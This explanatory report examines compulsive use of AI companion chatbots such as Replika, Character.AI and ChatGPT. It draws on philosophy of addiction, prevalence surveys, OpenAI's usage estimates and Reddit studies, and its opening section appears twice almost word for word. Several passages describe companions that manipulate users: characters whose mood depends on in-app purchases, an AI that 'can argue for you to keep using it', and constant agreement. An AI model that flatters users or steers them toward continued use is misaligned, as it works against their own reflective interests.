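# Compulsive use of AI companions and whether it is value capture

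## What are AI companions, and what would make their use compulsive?

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance, roleplay or emotional support. Some are dedicated apps, such as Replika, which the company Luka has offered since 2017, and Character.AI, where users can create the characters they talk to. Others are general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which someone may open to draft an email and then use to talk about a bad day. Some users say they cannot stop. To measure or explain this complaint, researchers need to distinguish between using a chatbot for hours, loving it, failing to give it up, and disapproving of one's own use, because each can happen without the others.

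### What happens in a session

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes companions from general assistants by their purpose. A session with a general assistant ends once it has answered a question, whereas a companion has a persistent character that the user returns to for a relationship that is meant to continue.

Replika users begin by designing a character. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, the choices include skin tone, clothes, hobbies and personality traits, as well as a role such as friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner. Users then talk with the character by text, voice or video. Replika's App Store listing, written by its developer Luka, advertises a memory for the user's "people, plans, and goals", which would let a conversation continue from an earlier one, though one reviewer there complains that the character loses track of things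 they have only just discussed. Luka also promises check-ins "when it matters, not just when you open the app", so a session can start with a message from the software. Subscribers can set the relationship to romantic partner and roleplay during calls, and Replika's help page describes levels that bring daily coin rewards. According to eSafety, the character's mood depends partly on how often the user talks to it and how many gifts or coins the user buys for it through in-app purchases.

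Character.AI leans further towards fiction. *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a software directory's entry from late 2026, lists user-made characters, voice calls and memory pins. It also summarises recent App Store reviews, in which people praise the roleplay and storytelling but complain about adverts and new age checks. For many of these reviewers, using the app is probably closer to reading an interactive novel than to having a friendship.

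Manzini, Keeling and colleagues argue in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024) that a user could form a relationship with any conversational assistant, including one for tutoring or office work. Fluent language, use of the first person and memory of earlier exchanges all make this more likely. Repeated use also helps, since people usually need many encounters to grow close to anyone. In the paper's example, a young person learning to code with an AI tutor starts confiding in it.

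Companion apps and general-purpose assistants overlap in how people use them. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and asked them to rank sixteen roles for it. Replika users ranked "friend" highest, at an average of 4.0. ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" highest, at 2.8, and "friend" much lower, at 9.8. Branding therefore predicted use fairly well, but Replika users ranked "assistant" level with "partner", and in 30 follow-up interviews the researchers found people using Replika as a writing aid and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. They recruited through a survey platform and social media groups for each chatbot, so the participants were keen users, and the results don't show how common this overlap is among other people.

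### Heavy use, attachment, compulsion and disapproval

Heavy use is measured in hours, messages, or consecutive days. Companies can get these figures directly from their logs, which is one reason heavy use tends to serve as a proxy for things that are harder to measure.

Attachment is a feeling, and a survey by Manoli and colleagues shows that it is only loosely related to how much time people spend with a chatbot. All the participants were heavy users, but on a scale from 0 to 10 for love towards the chatbot, Replika users averaged 6.6 and ChatGPT users 2.4. Earlier research that Manoli and colleagues review also found that people could still value their Replika relationship after they had started talking to it less.

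Compulsive use concerns control. The person finds it hard to cut back, and the signs are failed attempts to stop or sessions that regularly run past what the person intended. Somebody who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day and drops it when a new job starts is a heavy user without being a compulsive one; somebody else may spend forty minutes a day and fail at every attempt to quit. (A clinician would want more than this, harm above all, before diagnosing an addiction.)

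Difficulty stopping can come from a sense of duty rather than craving. CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI*, an account of a discussion at Princeton University, cites a finding by Laestadius and colleagues (2024) that some people treated Replika as though it had feelings and needs, and felt obliged to look after it. According to CITP, typical technology addictions lack this caretaking. In a mild example, a reviewer on Replika's App Store page who may not manage to say hello on busy days would like the character to have another AI for company, because "he has mentioned boredom and loneliness". A questionnaire that covered only urges would miss people who keep using a companion out of duty.

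Finally, use is unendorsed when the person disapproves of it after informed reflection, away from the moment of use. Shame would be a poor guide to this, because a person can be ashamed of something they think is all right. Manoli and colleagues found shame levels of 7.2 out of 10 among Replika users and 5.6 among ChatGPT users, but their interviewees also struggled to reconcile the relationship with social norms, so the shame may not reflect their own disapproval.

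## What are AI companions, and what would make their use compulsive?

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance, roleplay or emotional support. Some are dedicated apps, such as Replika, which Luka has offered since 2017, and Character.AI, where users can create the characters they talk to. Others are general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which someone may use to draft an email and then to talk about a bad day. Some users say they cannot stop. Measuring or explaining this complaint requires distinguishing between using a chatbot for hours, loving it, failing to give it up, and disapproving of one's own use, because each can happen without the others.

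### What happens in a session

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes companions from assistants by purpose. A session with a general assistant ends once it has answered a question, whereas a companion is built around a persistent character that the user returns to for a relationship meant to continue.

Replika users begin by designing a character. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, they can choose features such as skin tone, clothes, hobbies and personality traits, and roles such as friend, sibling, mentor and romantic partner. They then talk to the character by text, voice or video. In the App Store, Replika's developer, Luka, advertises that it remembers the user's "people, plans, and goals", so a conversation can continue an earlier one, though one reviewer complains that the character loses track of things they have only just discussed. Luka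 also promises check-ins "when it matters, not just when you open the app", so the software can start a session by messaging the user. Subscribers can set the relationship to romantic partner and roleplay during calls, and Replika's help page describes levels that bring daily coin rewards. According to eSafety, the character's mood depends partly on how often the user talks to it and how many gifts or coins, which are in-app purchases, the user gives it.

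Character.AI focuses more on fiction. *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a software directory's entry from late 2026, lists user-made characters, voice calls and memory pins. In the recent App Store reviews it summarises, users praise the roleplay and storytelling and complain about adverts and new age checks. Many of them probably treat the app more like an interactive novel than a friend.

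General assistants can also become companions. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) argues that a user could form a relationship with any conversational assistant, including one for tutoring or office work. Fluent language, use of the first person and memory of earlier exchanges make this more likely. Repeated use does too, since people usually need many encounters before they grow close to anyone. One of the paper's examples is a young person learning to code with an AI tutor who starts confiding in it.

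Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants overlap in how people use them. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and asked them to rank sixteen roles for it. Replika users ranked "friend" highest, at an average of 4.0. ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" highest, at 2.8, and "friend" much lower, at 9.8. So the branding predicts the use fairly well. But Replika users ranked "assistant" level with "partner", and 30 follow-up interviews found people using Replika as a writing aid and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. The participants were keen users, recruited through a survey platform and social media groups for each chatbot, so the results don't show how common this overlap is among other users.

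### Heavy use, attachment, compulsion and disapproval

Heavy use is measured in hours, messages, or consecutive days. Companies can get these numbers directly from their logs, which makes them a convenient stand-in for things that are harder to measure.

Attachment is a feeling, and it is only loosely related to how much time people spend with a chatbot. In a survey by Manoli and colleagues, every participant was a heavy user, but Replika users rated their love for the chatbot at an average of 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, while ChatGPT users averaged 2.4. Manoli and colleagues also review earlier research which found that people could still value their relationship with Replika after they started talking to it less.

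Compulsive use concerns control. The person finds it hard to cut back, and the signs are failed attempts to stop or sessions that regularly run past what the person intended. Somebody who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day and drops it when a new job starts is a heavy user without being a compulsive one; somebody else may spend forty minutes a day and fail at every attempt to quit. (A clinician would want more than this, harm above all, before diagnosing an addiction.)

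People can find it hard to stop using an AI companion because they feel responsible for it, even if they don't crave it. CITP's *Emotional Reliance on AI*, an account of a discussion at Princeton University, cites a finding by Laestadius and colleagues (2024) that some people treated Replika as though it had feelings and needs, and felt obliged to look after it. CITP regards this caretaking as something that typical technology addictions lack. In a mild example, a reviewer on Replika's App Store page who may be too busy to say hello some days would like the character to have another AI for company, because "he has mentioned boredom and loneliness". A questionnaire only about urges would miss people who stay out of a sense of duty.

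Use is unendorsed when the person does not approve of it after informed reflection, away from the moment of use. Shame is a poor guide to this, because people can feel ashamed of something they think is perfectly all right. Manoli and colleagues found shame scores of 7.2 out of 10 among Replika users and 5.6 among ChatGPT users, but their interviewees also struggled to reconcile the relationship with social norms, so the shame may not mean that they disapproved of their use. The Replika users also averaged 6.6 for love but only 1.4 for respect, a combination that Manoli and colleagues call paradoxical.

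### Frankfurt's addicts

The standard philosophical tools for separating control from approval come from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as whichever first-order desire actually moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire about desires. His example is a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better. The physician may have no wish to act on the craving. When someone does want a particular desire to be their will, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he holds that having such volitions is essential to being a person.

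He then imagines three addicts with the same physical condition and the same irresistible urge. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. He can meaningfully describe what moves him as "a force other than his own", because he has sided with his desire to abstain. The wanton addict may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants his craving to move him, and he has no view about which of his desires should prevail. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would take steps to restore the craving if it began to fade.

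Frankfurt argues that a willing addict's will is not free, since he would take the drug whether or not he wanted to be the sort of person who takes it. He still takes it "of his own free will", because the desire that moves him is also the one he wants to be moved by. According to Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over their actions but differ in whether those actions express the self.

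Companion use allows the same combinations, along with two more for people who could stop easily. The four users here are invented.

| | Endorses the use | Does not endorse the use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to stop** | Ines plays out a detective story with a Character.AI persona most evenings. She skipped it for a fortnight's holiday without much noticing, and thinks it a good hobby. | Piotr tells ChatGPT about his day on the train home. He thinks he ought to ring his brother instead. When his phone broke he did so for a month, with no trouble, and then drifted back. |
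| **Hard to stop** | Maureen, who is housebound, talks to her Replika every night. She tried to cut down when money was short, and failed three times. She has talked it over with her daughter and wants to keep it. | Dan deletes his companion app on Sundays and has it back by Tuesday. He wants his evenings for his friends, and has wanted this for a year. |

Use of a companion can be both endorsed and compulsive, like Maureen's, or neither, like Piotr's. A survey that counted failed attempts to quit would group Maureen with Dan, while a survey of satisfaction would group her with Ines. The remedies differ too. Dan might be grateful for a lock on the app, but Maureen would resent it and Piotr hardly needs one.

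Even someone who endorses her companion, as Maureen does, has little protection against the company's decisions if she cannot leave it. Manzini and colleagues recall that when Luka discontinued some of Replika's features, users went to social media in distress, and some felt that they had lost a best friend.

The right-hand and left-hand columns also don't divide users as neatly as they appear to. Some users will be nearer to Frankfurt's wanton, with no opinion about their use until a researcher asks for one. Others will have conflicting second-order desires, which Frankfurt allows for. Frankfurt's account doesn't restrict how a person arrives at a second-order volition, which is a problem here because, as a participant in the CITP discussion observed, "The AI can argue for you to keep using it." Stigma can have the opposite effect and lead people to disown a habit that does them good. This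 is why endorsement must come from reflection that is informed and happens away from the chat. These conditions cannot guarantee a sound judgement, but they remove the most obvious source of interference.

### Wanting and liking

Enjoyment is separate from both compulsion and endorsement. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, distinguish "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure it gives, and argue that the brain chemical dopamine drives wanting but not liking. They describe early experiments in which rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in certain brain regions never sought food on their own, but still showed the normal facial signs of pleasure when a sweet solution reached their mouths. Their theory is that repeated drug use makes the wanting system over-react to cues in vulnerable people, so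 that wanting grows while liking stays level or falls. In a ten-year study of drinkers that they cite, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, but liking it about as much as before. Robinson and Berridge now think something similar can develop without a drug, based on evidence from gambling, binge eating and compulsive sexual behaviour. If it also happens with companions, a notification could draw someone into a conversation they get little from, or into one they thoroughly enjoy. Asking users whether they like their companion therefore cannot settle whether they use it compulsively. Nor can it settle whether they endorse that use, since Dan may enjoy his Tuesdays without endorsing how he spends them.

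Robinson and Berridge also take a less absolute view of compulsion than Frankfurt, who describes an urge that can't be resisted. They grant that addicted people can sometimes resist, respond to incentives and often choose when to use. In what they call a motivational compulsion, the person still chooses and may hold out many times, but eventually gives in because the temptation keeps returning at an unusual strength. On this view, "hard to stop" comes in degrees, and a weekend away from the app is weak evidence that someone's use isn't compulsive. Trying the app is also weak evidence that someone will become addicted. Even for heroin, Robinson and Berridge put the share of people who become addicted after trying it at 25 to 40 percent.

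### Value capture is a different charge

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) uses the term "value capture" for cases where a simplified value from outside, typically a number, comes to dominate someone's reasoning in some part of life without being modified. His opening example is two friends on a long European holiday who turned down the opera and cancelled dinners because their FitBit step counters showed too few steps.

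The friends in the story could apparently have taken their FitBits off. The problem was what they had come to care about. Nguyen counts willing adoption of an outside value as capture too, though he exempts people who use a step count as a tool and occasionally check whether it still serves their own richer idea of health. Dan fails to stop, but his values are intact. He knows that he wants his friends, and he is miserable about the evenings. A captured user could look much more like Ines. Someone might take up Replika for company and end up arranging her days around raising its level. She could quit but would see no reason to. Her endorsement of the habit would not be reassuring, because she would be judging it by the number she had come to value in place of company.

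## How many people use AI companions, and how many struggle to stop?

Surveys give a rough idea of how many people turn to AI for company or emotional support, though the results vary widely depending on the question. They are much less useful for estimating how many people struggle to stop.

### National surveys

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, questioned 2,028 UK adults before a month-long trial of chatbot conversations. A third (33%) had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, so most of that third were occasional users. Heavy users of AI in general were eleven times as likely as others to have used it this way. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 60-year-old had a little over half the odds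 of a 30-year-old.

Few of these people used apps like Replika. Kirk and colleagues report that 5% used AI designed for companionship, while 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. Only 33% of the sample had sought company or support, so the 68% is presumably a share of that group. If the 5% is too, dedicated apps reached fewer than 2% of the whole sample. The sample matched the UK census, but everyone in it had agreed to talk to an AI every weekday for a month. Matching to the census doesn't correct for that, so the 33% may well be too high for the country as a whole.

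For the United States, the Pew Research Center runs surveys on a panel of randomly selected adults. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 of them and asked the 2,605 who used chatbots, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" Emotional support and companionship were separate items on the list. McClain, Anderson and colleagues had surveyed teenagers for Pew a few months earlier. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, got much higher figures for teenagers, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites in *Friend or Tool?*

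| Sample | Date | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,028 UK adults (Kirk and colleagues) | Published 2025 | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support, in the past year | 33% |
| 5,119 US adults (Gottfried and colleagues) | February 2026 | Emotional support or advice, "ever use" | 10% |
| The same adults | February 2026 | Companionship, "ever use" | 4% |
| US teenagers aged 13 to 17 (McClain and colleagues) | September to October 2025 | Casual conversation, have used | 16% |
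| The same teenagers | September to October 2025 | Emotional support or advice, have used | 12% |
| US teenagers (Common Sense Media) | 2025 | AI companions, have tried | 72% (52% regularly) |

Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between the British and American adults. Kirk and colleagues combined three purposes, including the broad category of "social interaction". At most 14% of American adults used chatbots for either of Pew's two purposes, which is the total if nobody used them for both, and "advice" could include help with wording an apology. Pew's cumulative response rate was also low, at 3% after refusals and drop-outs at every stage. Pew weights the answers to match the population, but weighting cannot fully make up for people who never take part.

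Pew's percentages also double when counted as shares of chatbot users, because half of US adults don't use chatbots. Among those who do, 20% look for emotional support or advice and 8% for companionship. Younger adults do this more, as Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports. As in Britain, dedicated companion apps have far fewer users than general-purpose chatbots, with 3% of US adults using Character.AI and 44% using ChatGPT.

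The two sets of teenage figures are harder to reconcile. Jungco (2026), in *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows*, reports that nearly two-thirds of the teenagers in Pew's survey had used any chatbot. Common Sense Media found that more, 72%, had tried an AI companion, so the two organisations almost certainly defined a companion differently. Gizmodo cites a narrower Common Sense Media finding that about one in three teenagers use chatbots for social interaction and relationships. This is closer to Pew's figures and a better guide to companionship than the 72%.

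### OpenAI's usage data

Companies can count what users do without relying on users' memories. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities sorted ChatGPT messages by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games or roleplay 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A Harvard Business Review article based on forums such as Reddit and Quora had ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. The blog post *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* points out that the message data differ sharply from that ranking.

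A small share of messages can come from a much larger share of people. If a woman sends ChatGPT a hundred messages a month and two are about her divorce, Pew would count her among the people who use chatbots for emotional support. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is still about 48 million.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, looked for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They used automated classifiers, so no human read the conversations. Each classifier uses a language model to check for one thing, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey" or another pet name. One checks for potentially compulsive or unhealthy use. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, emotional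 cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations.

Emotional use is therefore very concentrated, but the study cannot show how common it is among ChatGPT users. Phang and colleagues built their heavy-user group from people who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on some day, then kept those who spoke mostly English. Voice users are unusual. In a preliminary check of about 400,000 conversations, most of the classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice as in text. Phang and colleagues also collected 4,076 survey responses, in which only a minority thought of ChatGPT as a friend. But the survey was a voluntary pop-up on the ChatGPT website, and people who feel strongly about a chatbot may be more willing to respond.

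OpenAI published an estimate for its whole user base in October 2025. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it put the share of weekly users whose messages indicate "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT" at around 0.15%, and the share of such messages at 0.03%. To get these figures, OpenAI wrote a guide that distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It then estimated how often the concerning patterns occur in real conversations. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had announced more than 800 million weekly users that same month, as reported in WeRSM's *ChatGPT hits 800 million weekly active users*. Multiplying the two gives:

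0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 users a week

One in 667 weekly ChatGPT users shows these signs, a total of 1.2 million people. The percentage is tiny because almost everyone uses ChatGPT for something else, but the total is large because ChatGPT has so many users. The percentage is the better guide to what a typical user experiences, though someone planning a support service would need the total.

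### What the 0.15% leaves open

Because the percentage is so small, the detector's mistakes can distort the estimate a lot. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. If the detector wrongly flagged just one in a thousand of the other users, those errors would account for 800,000 of the 1.2 million. The detector must also miss some people, which lowers the estimate. OpenAI did not publish an error rate with the estimate, and it warned that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

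The number of users is uncertain too. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. At the same rate of attachment, that would mean 1.8 million people, but there is little reason to assume the rate has stayed the same. The 1.2 billion may not all be separate people, either. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI's researchers counted logins, plus browser cookies for visitors without an account, so someone with two accounts could be counted twice. OpenAI may have changed the method since.

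A weekly figure also doesn't measure how many people go through such a period over a year. The yearly total is 1.2 million if the same people show signs of attachment every week, but many times higher if different people do so each month. In the British survey, four times as many people had used AI for company or support in the past year as did so weekly.

Finally, the rate depends heavily on which users are counted. The 0.15% figure is a share of all ChatGPT users, including people who only want help with a spreadsheet, so the rate among people who use it for companionship must be higher. If they made up 8% of its users, as they do of American chatbot users, and all the attached users were among them, the rate within this group would be about 1.9%, or one in 53. Both assumptions are crude, and some people who are attached to ChatGPT would not describe their use as companionship.

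### Complaints about GPT-5

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger percentage. The paper covers 137,154 posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers used software to find recurring topics and a language model to label the posts. About 3.5% of the posts discussed using ChatGPT for therapy or feeling attached to it. Posts on both topics became more frequent soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

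In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, and many users complained on the forum. Dai and colleagues counted 4,898 posts between August 7 and 14, of which 1,332 expressed frustration with a version of the product, objected to the loss of GPT-4o, or reported missing conversations. They found emotional engagement in 406 of the 1,332 (30.5%), a share they treat as a minimum. Of the 406 posts, 164 had a therapy or companionship label. They found the other 242 by looking more closely at the complaints about GPT-4o and missing conversations, where some users objected to emotional limits on the new model and others wrote of grief.

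They contrast the 30.5% with the roughly 2% of ChatGPT messages that concern companionship or emotional matters, and take the gap as some evidence of how much this kind of use matters to people, which seems reasonable. But the gap doesn't show that emotional use is fifteen times as common as the message data suggest. The 2% is a share of messages across all uses of ChatGPT, while the 30.5% is a share of complaints on one forum, in the week when people attached to GPT-4o had most reason to complain. The same 406 posts make up 8.3% of all posts that week.

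People also post about what they find new or upsetting, and few would post about a routine use such as fixing a spreadsheet with ChatGPT. If 2% of users were emotionally engaged, and each were 20 times as likely as any other user to post a complaint, they would write 29% of the complaints. Dai and colleagues point out that Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated.

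Forum posts are better evidence of change over time. Dai and colleagues show that their monitoring method could have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it. But grief at losing GPT-4o is a sign of attachment, and people can feel it without ever having tried to stop using the model.

### Failed attempts to stop

None of these figures counts people who have tried to cut back and failed. The national surveys and OpenAI's analyses don't provide a representative estimate of that number, so the share of companion users whose use is compulsive remains unknown. In a June 2026 Pew survey of another 3,488 US adults, 39% thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought the opposite, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*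 (2026). Most respondents presumably don't use chatbots this way themselves, so these are mostly opinions about other people's use.

Kirk and colleagues mention that half of Americans describe themselves as addicted to their phones, so a survey asking people whether they feel addicted to a chatbot would probably count many who have never tried to stop using it. It would be better to ask whether they had tried to use it less in the past year, and what happened. The failure rate would still depend on the denominator. If 100 out of 1,000 companion users had tried to cut back and 40 had failed, the rate would be 4% of users but 40% of those who tried. The survey should also include former users, because a sample of current users leaves out everyone who quit successfully and makes stopping look harder than it is.

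Existing data are a poor guide to how many users struggle to stop. People join forums about quitting because they are struggling, so counts of symptoms there can show what the struggle is like but not how common it is. Studies that rely on volunteers, including one of Character.AI users, can compare heavier and lighter users within the sample, but their percentages describe only the people who chose to take part. A larger sample would not fix this if the same sort of people volunteered.

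Data on time spent avoid the problem of relying on volunteers, but they don't measure users' intentions. In Pew's February survey, 8% of chatbot users said they used chatbots "almost constantly", but the question covered every purpose, including work. Company logs measure minutes more exactly but don't record motives either. Dan, the invented user who deletes his companion app every Sunday and reinstalls it by Tuesday, would look the same in the company's logs as someone who just doesn't use the app on Mondays. If he switched to ChatGPT and talked to it just as much, he would appear in those logs to have quit.

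## Does heavy companion use meet the criteria for a behavioural addiction?

Heavy use alone does not meet the criteria for a behavioural addiction, because the usual criteria concern control, distress and harm, and none sets a limit on hours. Some companion users do describe losing control and neglecting the rest of their lives, much as problem gamers do. But nearly all these descriptions come from people who chose to post about their struggles on Reddit, and the researchers who analysed the posts did not examine the people who wrote them.

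### Three standards

Doctors classify mental disorders with two main manuals, DSM-5 and ICD-11, and neither lists a chatbot disorder. Even *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*, which treats the condition as real, notes that DSM-5 does not include it. Researchers therefore borrow each manual's criteria for gaming disorder, or the psychologist Mark Griffiths's general model of behavioural addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises all three.

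Griffiths's model has six components. Salience means the activity dominates a person's thoughts, and mood modification means they use it to change how they feel. Tolerance means they need more of it to get the same effect, and withdrawal means they feel bad when they can't do it. Conflict means it interferes with the rest of their life, and relapse means they fail to cut down.

DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, has nine criteria for internet gaming disorder: preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, tolerance, loss of control, loss of other interests, continuing despite known problems, deceiving others about the amount of play, playing to escape, and harm to important parts of life, such as a career. A diagnosis requires at least five within 12 months. ICD-11, from the World Health Organization, describes gaming disorder by three features, which typically last 12 months: impaired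 control, giving gaming increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuing despite negative consequences.

These standards can give different results for the same person. Suppose someone thinks about her companion all day, misses it when she is away, needs longer sessions than she used to, lies about how long they last and uses them to escape her worries. If DSM-5's gaming criteria applied to chatbots, she would meet five of them, even with her job and friendships intact. She would not fit ICD-11's description unless she had also lost control and carried on despite some harm. Dan, the invented user who keeps reinstalling his app, comes closer to that description, since he has been failing to stop for a year and misses evenings with his friends because of it. None of the three standards depends on whether the person approves of the activity on reflection, so Frankfurt's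 willing addict could receive a diagnosis too.

### What self-described addicts report

Shen and colleagues collected posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums, written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. They found the forums by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", and used software to pick out the most relevant posts. In an early round of coding, the three coders disagreed mostly about people discussing chatbot addiction in general, so they narrowed the study to people describing their own addiction, which left 334 of 794 entries.

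Shen and colleagues sorted these entries into three types. In escapist roleplay (125 entries), people become absorbed in fictional worlds they create with the chatbot. In the pseudosocial companion type (86), they become attached to it as if to a real person. In the epistemic rabbit hole type (13), they can't stop asking it questions, which is compulsive use but hardly companionship. The remaining entries had no clear type. Shen and colleagues trace all three types to the "AI Genie" phenomenon, their term for users being able to get exactly what they want with very little effort. Users also blamed particular design features, such as the chatbot's constant agreement.

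Roleplayers and people attached to a companion seem to start from different problems. Among roleplayers who mentioned their circumstances, 22 of 45 described maladaptive daydreaming, fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. Among those attached to a companion, 23 of 40 mentioned loneliness. The remedies that helped also differed, though the numbers are tiny. Substitutes such as writing stories or taking up a hobby helped in 18 of 19 roleplay cases. Making real connections helped all four companion users who reported trying it and none of the three roleplayers. Thirteen people found simply trying to break the habit helpful, and 15 did not.

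Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. Of those, 55.3% described salience, 32.0% conflict, 22.8% relapse, 19.3% withdrawal and 14.2% mood modification. As a share of all 334 entries, salience falls to 33% and relapse to 13%. Neither set of percentages gives the true rate of these symptoms, because nobody asked people about each one, and someone who had relapsed might not have mentioned it. People were also included because they called themselves addicted, so many would be expected to describe conflict or failed attempts to stop.

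One of the longer accounts shows how the criteria apply in practice. The writer had started using chatbots for fun about a year earlier, and by the end was talking to them into the early hours before work. They had given up writing fan fiction, thought about one bot during the day as if it were a person, were too ashamed to tell anyone, and kept putting off quitting. Under DSM-5 this looks like preoccupation, loss of interests, continuing despite known problems and probably loss of control. Deception would be a fifth criterion if keeping quiet counts. The post doesn't mention whether the late nights affected the writer's work, which a clinician would also want to know. By the time they posted, the writer had removed every chatbot from their devices and cancelled a subscription.

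Teenagers give similar accounts. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts from the Character.AI forum by users whose posts suggested they were 13 to 17. The researchers searched for terms such as "addict", "unhealthy" and "quit", used a language model to find the teenagers' posts, and removed irrelevant ones by hand. One researcher then coded the posts against Griffiths's components, reviewing decisions with the others.

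Conflict was the most common component. In 18.9% of posts, teenagers were frustrated that they couldn't stop use they considered excessive, and in 12.6% they put Character.AI ahead of everything else. One had skipped classes to use it, and another had logged 89 hours of screen time in a week. Relapse appeared in 4.7% of posts. Namvarpour, quoted in Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*, called this "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use", which fairly describes the posts about failing to quit.

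Other teenagers stopped when their circumstances changed. In 18 posts, use fell after the writer made friends, started a relationship or found other priorities, and in 17, the writer left because new content filters had made the bots dull. One of those who lost interest had been spending more than ten hours a day on the site. For these teenagers, what Robinson and Berridge call "wanting" seems to have faded, so even very heavy use doesn't always involve that kind of compulsion.

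### Tolerance and mood modification

Tolerance has the least support of Griffiths's six components. Shen and colleagues leave it out of their symptom table because they did not see people needing more and more time to get the same effect. In the Drexel study, only five posts (1.6%) described an increase in use. The researchers coded another 13 as tolerance because the use had "started out innocent" and grown more serious, but ordinary hobbies, such as playing the guitar, can develop in the same way.

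Shen and colleagues suggest that tolerance may take another form with chatbots: people open more conversations or rely on the chatbot for more kinds of task and support. They cite research in which gamers rarely described tolerance as a need for more time and instead talked about chasing new rewards or story outcomes. This is plausible, but the looser definition would also cover someone who had simply found more uses for the product. To show tolerance, a study would need evidence that the person's earlier level of use no longer satisfied them.

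Mood modification, by contrast, is easy to find but means little by itself. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for Griffiths's signs on a much larger scale. They gave 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums to the language model Llama 3.3, which extracted 8,207 exchanges between people and their companions. The model assigned each companion a role, such as friend or coach, and labelled any signs of addiction in the exchange. Mood modification was the most common sign across the roles, and appeared in 38% of exchanges with companions cast as romantic partners. Disruption to daily life was more common with coaches (25%) than with friends (17%).

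In their prompt, Agarwal and colleagues counted seeking comfort, excitement or stress relief as mood modification. By that standard, most phone calls to a friend would be a sign of addiction. In one example, a user sent her AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and distracted at work, which they treat as both mood modification and salience. They also relabel tolerance as "attachment", and the prompt's example is someone who grew attached to a character and talked to him every day. A single exchange can rarely show dependence, because dependence is a pattern over months.

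The model's addiction labels are also uncertain. In a check on 40 exchanges, they matched human judgements with an accuracy of 0.80. If that means 32 correct out of 40, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 65% to 90%. The study also isn't fully independent of the Drexel one, because the six examples in its prompt match teenagers' posts quoted in that study almost word for word. *Frictionless Love* is more useful for comparing roles than for estimating how many people are addicted, and even the comparisons depend on what people choose to write about each role.

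### Withdrawal or grief?

Users can't prepare for a companion going offline, so their reactions might reveal withdrawal. Evidence about short outages is mostly anecdotal. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) mentions a user who would "obsessively refresh the page" until the site came back. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed relevant to teenagers. It reports that one person had a panic attack on waking to find the site down, but adds that an outage did not necessarily distress every user.

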